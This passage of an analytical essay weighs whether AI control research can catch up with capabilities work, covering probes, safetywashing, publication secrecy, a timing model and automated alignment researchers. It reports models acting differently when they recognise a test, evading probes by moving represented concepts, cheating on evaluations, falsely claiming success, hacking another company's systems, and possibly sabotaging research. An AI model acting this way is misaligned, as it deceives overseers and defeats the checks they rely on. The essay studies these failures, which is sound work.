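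Companies have since put Mamba layers into large models. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which combines them with attention. In 2025 Tencent used the same combination in Hunyuan-TurboS, a commercial model with 560 billion parameters. IBM released its Granite 4.0 models the same year, some of which have nine layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, for every layer of attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also combine the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a different layer, whose designers borrowed part of its mechanism from Mamba-2.

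The claim that nothing in this line had lasted is therefore out of date. But these models all keep some attention, and when combined with attention, H3 had only a small advantage over a design that failed the induction test. Mamba mainly helps these companies by reducing the computation needed to process long texts. That still helps them build more powerful systems, because they can use the saved computation for larger models or longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use anything similar.

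### What control researchers gained

Interpretability research has produced several methods that are useful for control, and some of them are of almost no use to builders. If builders always gained first, the research should have produced little for control by now.

The simplest is the *linear probe*. A network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. To make a probe, researchers collect examples of, say, harmful and harmless requests, and find weights w for which the sum

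w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w_nh_n

is high for the harmful requests and low for the others. In experiments by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, linear probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated interpretability methods did. They are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas using a second language model as a monitor might cost a hundred times as much.

Probes have reached 99.9 per cent accuracy at identifying harmful requests, even when the wording got past the model's own refusals. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests, it would catch 999 of the 1,000 harmful requests in ten million and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A company would therefore need a second check before blocking anyone. The probe still makes that check far less work, because it leaves about 11,000 requests to review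 instead of ten million, and it doesn't make the model better at mathematics or programming.

Interpretability also helps with the harder problem of models that behave well because they recognise a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found and weakened internal patterns connected with this recognition, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. They could not have learned this just by watching the model pass. But the method only works for patterns that researchers have found, and a model might represent the same recognition in other ways.

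In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability along with other methods. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. However, the successful teams also had the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed on its own.

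Other researchers have used interpretability during training. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) identified patterns in two small models that accompanied traits such as flattery. Subtracting a pattern from a finished model reduced the trait but could also reduce the model's general ability. It worked better to add the pattern while training the model on data that would otherwise have taught it the trait. Because the pattern was already present, training changed the model less in that direction, and when the researchers removed the pattern, the model flattered less and kept more of its ability. This method improves control without obviously making the model more powerful.

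Training a model directly against a probe is riskier. *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a model can evade the probe by moving or spreading out the concept the probe is meant to detect. For example, if a probe for deception reads only h₁, training that penalises a high reading may shift the same information to h₂. The probe then gives a low reading even though the model still deceives people. A builder who uses interpretability to make a network faster doesn't have this problem, because they can time the network directly.

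These results suggest that what researchers look for affects who benefits. One critic contrasted Anthropic's general study of transformers, which had inspired several papers on better architectures, with a smaller group's search for ways to change a model's behaviour by adding patterns to its internal numbers. He argued that general exploration turns up whatever is easiest to find, which is usually more useful for capabilities than for control, and that researchers who want to help with control should look specifically for what determines a model's values. A defender of general exploration replied that it can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Both are probably right, so the research most likely to find an unknown danger is also the most likely to help builders.

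Even successful control research can help builders sell their products. Amodei notes that the law requires some decisions, such as those on mortgages, to be explainable, which keeps opaque AI systems out of those markets. A company able to explain its model's decisions could sell it there. The company would gain commercially, and perhaps control would improve too, but the model wouldn't become more capable.

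### Measuring safety separately from capabilities

Individual cases can't show what usually happens, so some researchers have tried to measure how closely safety follows capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these scores that accounted for the most variation between models. They used this combination, which explained about three-quarters of the variation, as each model's capabilities score.

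They ranked the models by this score and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. For n models, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, swapping the fourth and fifth in one ranking reduces it from 1 to 0.9.

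Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with models' capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for a test of moral judgements and for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly. A developer could raise these scores just by making a more capable model. Scores depended less on capabilities in other tests, such as those measuring how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy and how well it resisted prompts designed to get round its safety training. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

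Ren and colleagues used the term *safetywashing* for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Their results support the overlap premise for some of what people call safety, but they don't show that safety research helps builders. Safety and capability scores would also be correlated if capability work improved safety scores, or if the companies with the best models spent the most on safety. The safety tests that were independent of capabilities matter more for the catch-up argument, because they show what builders won't achieve just by making models more powerful.

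Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed that researchers judge safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities. Suppose a model scores 50 for safety and 50 for capabilities. One method raises only its safety score to 60, while another raises both scores to 60. The methods would look equally good if researchers reported only safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer the first, because the added capabilities from the second may bring dangers that the safety test doesn't cover. They call a side effect on capabilities a *capabilities externality* and suggest, loosely, that researchers try to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio".

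A literal ratio of safety to capabilities would depend on the scales, since starting a test at 100 instead of 0 would change it. A better measure would be whether a method improves safety by more than its effect on capabilities would predict. If models typically gain 0.8 points in safety for each point in capabilities, a method that adds five points of capabilities and four of safety only matches the trend, while one that adds four points of safety and none of capabilities exceeds it.

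Some researchers argue that they need more capable systems to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already study many neglected problems, and that other people will build the more capable systems anyway. They also reject the argument that a well-intentioned company should advance capabilities to stay ahead of its rivals, because they doubt such a company could keep a large lead.

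Their proposal works for methods that people apply to a model, but it can't detect the kind of benefit Soares worries about. Olsson and colleagues' paper didn't make any model more capable, so its capabilities externality would have been zero when it came out. Its usefulness to builders became apparent only when Fu and colleagues designed something new.

### Withholding findings

If publication mainly benefits builders, control researchers could keep their findings private. In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its results internal by default. At the end of 2020, it announced that this private research had largely failed. Secrecy prevented outsiders from pointing out mistakes or building on partial results, though it may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails. Outsiders still can't judge whether the ideas needed to be kept secret.

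In a 2023 discussion of what their field should publish, the interpretability researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan identified three ways a finding could help builders. It could lead directly to a better model, inspire someone to design one, or provide tools that speed up ordinary development. They knew of no case of the first kind and cited H3 and Hyena as examples of the second. But they warned against taking much comfort from this, because interpretability hadn't done much for alignment either. Better tools would probably help both builders and alignment researchers.

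They also expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest. Suppose one paper in 20 gives builders a major advantage. A researcher who published five papers would have a 77 per cent chance that none of them gave builders such an advantage, and might wrongly conclude that publishing was safe. A paper that turned out to be dangerous would be almost impossible to withdraw, because other people would have copies or remember the main idea.

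Hobbhahn and Chan weigh this against the drawbacks of secrecy. Alignment probably needs many people who can combine and correct each other's work. Newcomers without personal contacts can't read private documents, and academics need publications to get jobs. Researchers also take more care over work that others will check. If alignment researchers publish nothing, fewer people will enter the field, and some who would have joined will instead spend their careers making AI more powerful.

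Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share each finding. Researchers could show a fundamental insight to a few trusted colleagues first, but publish widely when they had only found another example of a known mechanism. Methods for detecting something inside a model seemed less risky because they rarely suggest a new architecture. It can still help to keep some tests for deception unpublished, because a company that trained its models against every published test could no longer trust the results.

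Several researchers who were consulted thought the field worried too much. One said that anyone whose research would be harmful to publish should probably choose a different project. Another wanted the field to set up confidentiality agreements and trusted networks early, because doing so would be harder once somebody had a dangerous result. Both positions depend on researchers recognising such a result. That would have been difficult with induction heads, because the paper on them described a simple pattern in existing models and contained no design for a better model.

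Secrecy is also a poor fit for control research, because the people who need the results are often the builders. A laboratory that kept its results to itself could not help anyone else control their systems, and if it told only the companies with the most powerful models, it would be telling the builders best able to use them. It could perhaps hand over a finished probe without explaining how it found the pattern the probe detects, but it would have to explain any insight that developers needed to understand to train a safer model.

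Many control researchers already work for builders. Olsson and colleagues were Anthropic employees, and Amodei co-wrote their paper. Had Anthropic kept induction heads secret, the designers of H3 would have had to work without that finding, but Anthropic's own builders would have known about it from the start.

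## Whether control research can gain on the builders

When two groups learn something at the same time, the one with less work left can finish first. Anthropic's builders knew about induction heads as soon as its safety researchers did, but neither group could do much with the finding until it had solved other problems. Whether control research can catch up therefore depends as much on how long those problems take each group as on how much knowledge the groups share.

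### A simple model of the timing

A small model makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose builders and control researchers both need the same shared findings before they can do anything else, and that they pool what they learn and complete this part at time T. The builders then have an amount B of build-only work left, which they do at a rate b. The control researchers have an amount C of control-only work, which they do at a rate c. The builders finish at T + B/b and the control researchers at T + C/c. Since T appears in both sums, control comes first only if

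C/c < B/b

Suppose three building teams and one control team each do one unit of work a year, so b = 3 and c = 1. If B is 6 and C is 9, the builders need 2 more years after T and the control researchers need 9, so control is ready 7 years late. If the shared part is 12 units, the four teams complete it in 3 years. The builders have their system in year 5, and control is ready in year 12.

More overlap can shorten the lag, but the amount of overlap doesn't determine who finishes first. Suppose 3 units of each group's separate work turn out to be the same. B falls to 3 and C to 6, and the lag falls from 7 years to 5, because the builders' three teams now do most of the work on those 3 units, which the control team would have done alone. If 6 units turn out to be the same, the lag falls to 3 years. But B is then zero, so the builders finish as soon as the shared part is done, and control can't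 finish first however many people work on it. A large overlap therefore keeps control close behind the builders but makes it hard for control to overtake them.

The model favors control in one respect, because it assumes that neither group benefits until the shared part is complete. Under the order premise, the builders would benefit earlier.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

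| Change | System built | Control ready | Control's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 years |
| Builders stop build-only work for 4 years | Year 9 | Year 12 | 3 years |
| Builders spend 2 years on control first | Year 7 | Year 6 | None |
| Control team keeps its findings secret | Year 6 | Year 12 | 6 years |
| Both groups keep their findings secret | Year 6 | Year 21 | 15 years |
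| Builders follow a recipe | Year 2 | Year 21 | 19 years |

A pause shortens the lag by its own length, so control comes first only if the pause lasts more than 7 years. The pause also has to be limited to work needed only for building. If everyone stopped work on the shared part for 4 years, both groups would finish 4 years later and the lag would still be 7 years. A 2-year pause is enough if the builders work on control during it. Four teams complete 8 of the 9 control units in that time, and the control team completes the last one before the builders finish their system.

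Secrecy helps the control team very little here. If it reads what the builders publish but keeps its own results private, the builders have to do the whole shared part themselves, which takes 4 years instead of 3. If the builders respond by keeping their results private too, the control team has to do all 12 shared units alone and, because it is smaller, loses more than the builders do.

Builders who follow a recipe skip the shared part. Even if trial and error tripled the work they had left, they would finish in year 6, still 15 years before the control researchers. This case is probably the closest to present-day AI. The overlap premise may still be true, but the builders no longer help produce the shared findings.

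Control researchers could also do some of their work in advance, as Byrnes recommends. If they had completed 8 of the 9 control units before the shared part began, control would be ready a year before the system. But they can only do work in advance if it doesn't depend on the shared findings.

The real values of b and c are hard to estimate. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older count of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, against at least 100,000 people working on machine learning and AI. If each group worked at a rate proportional to its size, control could come first only if the control-only work were less than a three-hundredth of the build-only work. This overstates the builders' advantage, because most of the 100,000 were not building the most powerful systems. Even so, control researchers would need a much shorter list of remaining problems than the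 builders have, or much more help.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

The model assumes that twice as many teams do the work in half the time. Soares thinks this is badly wrong for alignment. He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel in five-year projects, so 180 people could complete them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but if something brings it forward by two years, alignment fails, even if the other 900 person-years are complete.

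Soares doesn't claim that these figures are realistic, but he does expect time to be scarcer than researchers. Many people can share the work of observing how existing models behave, but it may not be possible to divide up the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compares that search to Einstein's work on general relativity, which took one person years of thought. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on half-right ideas before anyone can replace them. He expects only a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where it is too late.

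Suppose that 3 of the 9 control units in the timing model must be done one after another. Even with unlimited control teams, control would take 3 years after T, while the builders would take 2. Hiring could therefore reduce the lag from 7 years to 1, but no further.

This affects how to judge a project that helps both sides. Soares occasionally hears researchers say that their work does good overall because it advances alignment more than capabilities. Suppose a project completes 2 units of control work and also saves the builders 1 unit. With one control team, the project is worth doing, because the lag falls from 7 years to 5 years and 4 months. If there are plenty of control teams and any of them could have done the project's work, control still takes 3 years but the builders finish 4 months sooner, so the lag grows from 1 year to 1 year and 4 months. Soares believes the second situation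 is closer to the truth, and that people who offer two units of alignment for one of capabilities are giving up time for alignment work that was never in short supply.

He makes an exception for some highly theoretical research, even though it might also advance capabilities. A larger share of that research has to be done in sequence, and he thinks it would do more for alignment if it succeeded.

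One critic doubted that a long sequence of alignment work could proceed separately from capabilities work, because questions about how to align an AI quickly become questions about how it learns and what architecture it has. Someone who theorises for decades without building anything to test their theories will probably make mistakes they can't detect. If that is right, the sequence exists, but control researchers can't complete it early, because some of the steps are experiments on systems that builders haven't made yet.

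### Choosing what comes first

*Differential technological development* is the idea that society should try to influence which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002. He thought people might not be able to prevent a dangerous technology for ever, but could slow it down and speed up the technologies that protect against it. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and funders. They distinguished technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against its effects, and substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as wind turbines in place of coal-fired power stations.

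According to the catch-up argument, this will not work for AI alignment because the protective knowledge and the dangerous knowledge are too closely linked. That link is less of a problem for defences and substitutes. Someone who develops better vaccines against engineered viruses learns hardly anything that would make a language model more powerful, so a funder could advance vaccines without advancing AI. A substitute would have to be an AI that did what customers want and was easier to control, and the people who developed it would themselves be builders.

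It is also hard to tell in advance which research has the right effect. Most of the ways today's work could help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can find plausible reasons for almost any conclusion, and they are likely to favour the conclusion that their own project does good.

Many people in AI companies instead think that alignment research can't get far without capable systems. *Against racing to AGI* opposes the race, but it gives two reasons for this view that some people use to defend racing. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. They may also need powerful systems to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

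The timing model shows how much difference the first reason could make. Suppose control researchers work twice as fast once the finished system exists. They complete 2 units before then and the remaining 7 in 3.5 years, which halves the lag from 7 years. But control still can't come first, because the faster work begins only when the builders have finished. To get ahead, control researchers would need a system that is informative but not yet dangerous, and the builders would have to pause there. If the builders reached that system a year after T, and control researchers then worked twice as fast, a pause of just over 3 years would be enough, instead of 7.

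Some researchers say they would accept such a pause when the time came. Soares doesn't believe it would last. Several companies are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time, AI companies are not good at keeping secrets, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is safe to go on.

The critic who thought alignment depended on capabilities also worried that if cautious researchers left capabilities work, the people still building AGI would be those who worried least, and they might have stopped listening to everyone else. The critic guessed that if a fifth of capabilities researchers switched to alignment, AGI would take only 5 to 10 per cent longer. This is a reason for cautious people to stay in AI companies, but it does not mean their capabilities research helps alignment.

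Nielsen doubts that finishing alignment first is the right goal. He thinks the main danger comes from the power that advanced AI would give people, whether or not the AI itself gets out of control. There may be a cheap, simple and undiscovered way to kill most of humanity, and a very capable AI could help someone find it. Even if a company aligned its own system perfectly, someone else could still build one without safeguards. Nielsen cites Esvelt's finding that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

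In the model's terms, Nielsen adds another list of work, including controls on laboratory equipment, laws and international agreements. All of this work has to be ready before the system is. Alignment research shortens the time available by making AI easier to sell, and the market pays for alignment but for very little of the other work.

Readers objected that an aligned AI might help with those other problems. It could predict that a technology was dangerous and refuse to develop it, much as physicists foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had split an atom. Others pointed out that an AI already in charge of robots and infrastructure could take over without inventing anything, so we would still need to prevent that, even if doing so isn't enough. Both objections seem right to me, but neither addresses Nielsen's complaint about the order of the work.

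### Making the builders wait

On most of these positions, control would benefit if builders waited, so it matters whether anyone can make them wait. *Against racing to AGI* describes how people who favour a race see the choice facing two countries. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

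The paper rejects this view, partly because one country's decision can influence the other's. Suppose a country that races can be sure its rival will race too, while one that holds back has a probability p that its rival will do the same. Racing then has a payoff of 2 and holding back has an average payoff of 3p, so holding back is better if p is more than two-thirds. The paper's numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little. But holding back is better only if the rival is likely enough to do the same, which is why people who want a slowdown spend so much effort on ways to verify one.

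By 2026 some of the builders were themselves asking for a slowdown. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September, Amodei argued in an essay for government regulation and a broader slowdown across the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also urged a slower pace. But industry leaders disagreed about how to achieve it, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, argued that AI companies would set a safe pace on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about the risks "a hoax".

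OpenAI had already stopped some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI mentioned the pause in an early September blog post about its progress in automating research.

So builders can stop, at least briefly, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI stopped because of a failure that had already harmed another company. That is closer to a factory halting a production line for repairs than to builders waiting for a theory of control. The calls for a slowdown go further, since they concern risks that haven't yet caused harm, but a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by pausing. Nobody has yet held back the most advanced AI for anything close to the years that control takes in the model.

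### When AI systems do the research

Builders might not have to wait so long if AI systems could do much of the control research, which would raise c in the model. But AI systems can also do the builders' research, which raises b.

If AI makes both groups ten times as fast, the builders need 0.2 years after T and the control researchers need 0.9. The lag falls from 7 years to about 8 months, but the control researchers still finish second, because an equal speed-up can't change which of C/c and B/b is larger. Some alignment researchers therefore fear that if control is behind when AI takes over most research, it will stay behind. A shorter lag also isn't necessarily safer, because it leaves less time for everything else that has to happen in the meantime, such as passing laws.

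The speed-up could be unequal, and Soares expects it to favour builders. But it might favour control, because builders need chips, electricity and long training runs, which more researchers don't immediately provide. Suppose one of the builders' 2 years is spent waiting for a training run, and AI speeds up all other work. If that work becomes ten times as fast, the builders need 1.1 years and the control researchers 0.9. In this example, control comes first whenever the speed-up is more than eightfold. Builders may find ways round the delay, though, since abundant research labour could help them get more out of the chips they already have.

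This is an instance of *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole job. As Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Whether AI labour helps control research catch up with the builders therefore depends largely on which group has more work that AI can't speed up.

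Carlsmith thinks checking results could be the main obstacle on the control side. In the fifth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, he compares three ways of judging research. In some work, famously including capabilities research, people only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science they ask whether a result is interesting and whether a theory fits the data, which is harder but has a good record. In philosophy and similar fields they mostly have to think about the question, and they have often failed to agree. Much alignment research is like ordinary science, but some of it is more like philosophy.

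He is still fairly optimistic. He suggests aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That should be no harder than aligning a far more intelligent system directly, since anyone who could align that system could also produce this one. Such an AI could then help with the rest. Even before that, AI systems could run many experiments on how to check other AI systems' work. Companies also need to check AI research on capabilities, so they have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, though they may not solve it in time.

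Critics doubt that there is a level of ability at which an AI can solve alignment but is too weak to be dangerous. They argue that an AI that spent years studying the motives of AI systems would surely notice if its own differed from its developers'. Even if there were such a level, competing companies might go straight past it. Defenders reply that the AI needs to be only slightly better than human experts, and that aligning such a system well enough to trust its research may be much easier than aligning one far beyond them.

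Carlsmith himself says an AI might sabotage its research or deliberately do it badly. He also thinks people could obtain a safe AI researcher and still fail because they gave it too little time or computing power. He therefore considers restraint in building more capable AI extremely important, even if automating the research works.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on whether AI can do alignment research comes from an August 2026 experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They worked on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they chose a small open model and asked AI agents to find ways to train it to behave better.

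Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. An evaluator scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings before trying again.

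On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a model from 60 to 80 on a test with a maximum of 100, this share is 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the shares. A method with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tests gets 0.3, while one with 0.5 on both gets 0.5. This rewards methods that reduce the failure in general over methods that do well on one test. When agents had only one test to improve on, the methods they found didn't carry over to others.

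With several tests, it did carry over. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the failure when another AI held conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Chen and colleagues do not regard the results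 as directly comparable.

In an early test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures. If this works more generally, a company could use each model to help align its successor.

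Anthropic's blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate, because the agents mitigated failures for which people had already built good tests. By Carlsmith's classification, Chen and colleagues had turned part of alignment into research where the aim is to make a number go up.

The results count against Soares's prediction that AI systems would be useful for capabilities long before they were useful for alignment, at least where progress is easy to measure. Soares could fairly answer that most of these failures concern a model's surface behavior, while his worry is about its aims.

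Builders may gain something from the work. The agents had to preserve the models' performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but a method that improved performance would also have passed. The set-up is also useful for building. Chen and colleagues published their code, and someone could replace the safety tests with tests of programming ability and let the agents search for ways to raise those scores.

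They also give a reason why control may still fall behind. Half-hour training runs let an agent try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and each attempted fix would take much longer to test. Alignment could then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Another monitor found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded these 39 attempts, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An AI more strongly driven to score well might manipulate the evaluation itself.

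### Research that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing alignment research could mislead people about safety even without trying to. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is often wrong in the same direction. They think alignment has more of these tasks than capabilities research. A builder can train a model, measure its performance and try again. An alignment researcher can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it shows.

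Combining the evidence is one such task. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three tests, while a safe model always passes. If the tests are independent, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing all three is less than 1 in 1,000. If the tests share a weakness, so that a dangerous model that passes one passes them all, the chance is about 1 in 46. An AI might report all three results correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe, because it treated the tests as independent.

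Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. Models already misrepresent their work on hard tasks. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases.

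In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake. In the timing model, control would appear to be ready in time when it wasn't.

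More intelligent AI might not fix this. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters who make this assumption expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that useful automated research depends on building institutions that can carry it out. If so, more capable AI could raise b while leaving c almost unchanged, because control research would still lack the institutions it needs. Institutions also take time to build, so waiting until the critical period to build them would be risky.

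### How much research AI already leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

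Anthropic assessed its own work from internal messages and documents, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The figure also measures who did the work, not how much faster it went. If people have to spend longer supervising, AI could take over a quarter of the work without making research a quarter faster.

The company also disclosed how it divided its computing power during one week in July. Safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for research that AI systems drove. If the pace of work were proportional to computing power, builders would work about 16 times as fast as control researchers overall, and about 7 times as fast in AI-driven research. Both ratios come from a single week at a company that puts unusual emphasis on safety. Ghaffary describes the safety share as going towards safety monitoring.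 Any of it used to watch the company's own agents would keep them in check, but might add little to what researchers know about control.

AI labour could help control research overtake capabilities research partly because a company can change how it divides that labour whenever it likes. Human researchers take years to train and can't all switch fields, but a company could move thousands of agents from capabilities to safety in a day. However, companies haven't always kept their promises to put resources into safety. OpenAI once committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning highly intelligent AI. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never honoured the commitment.

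More agents would also produce more work for people to check. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. If AI makes mistakes in alignment research that automated reviewers would also make, people will have to read much more of that research than this, and the number of qualified readers will limit how fast control research can advance.
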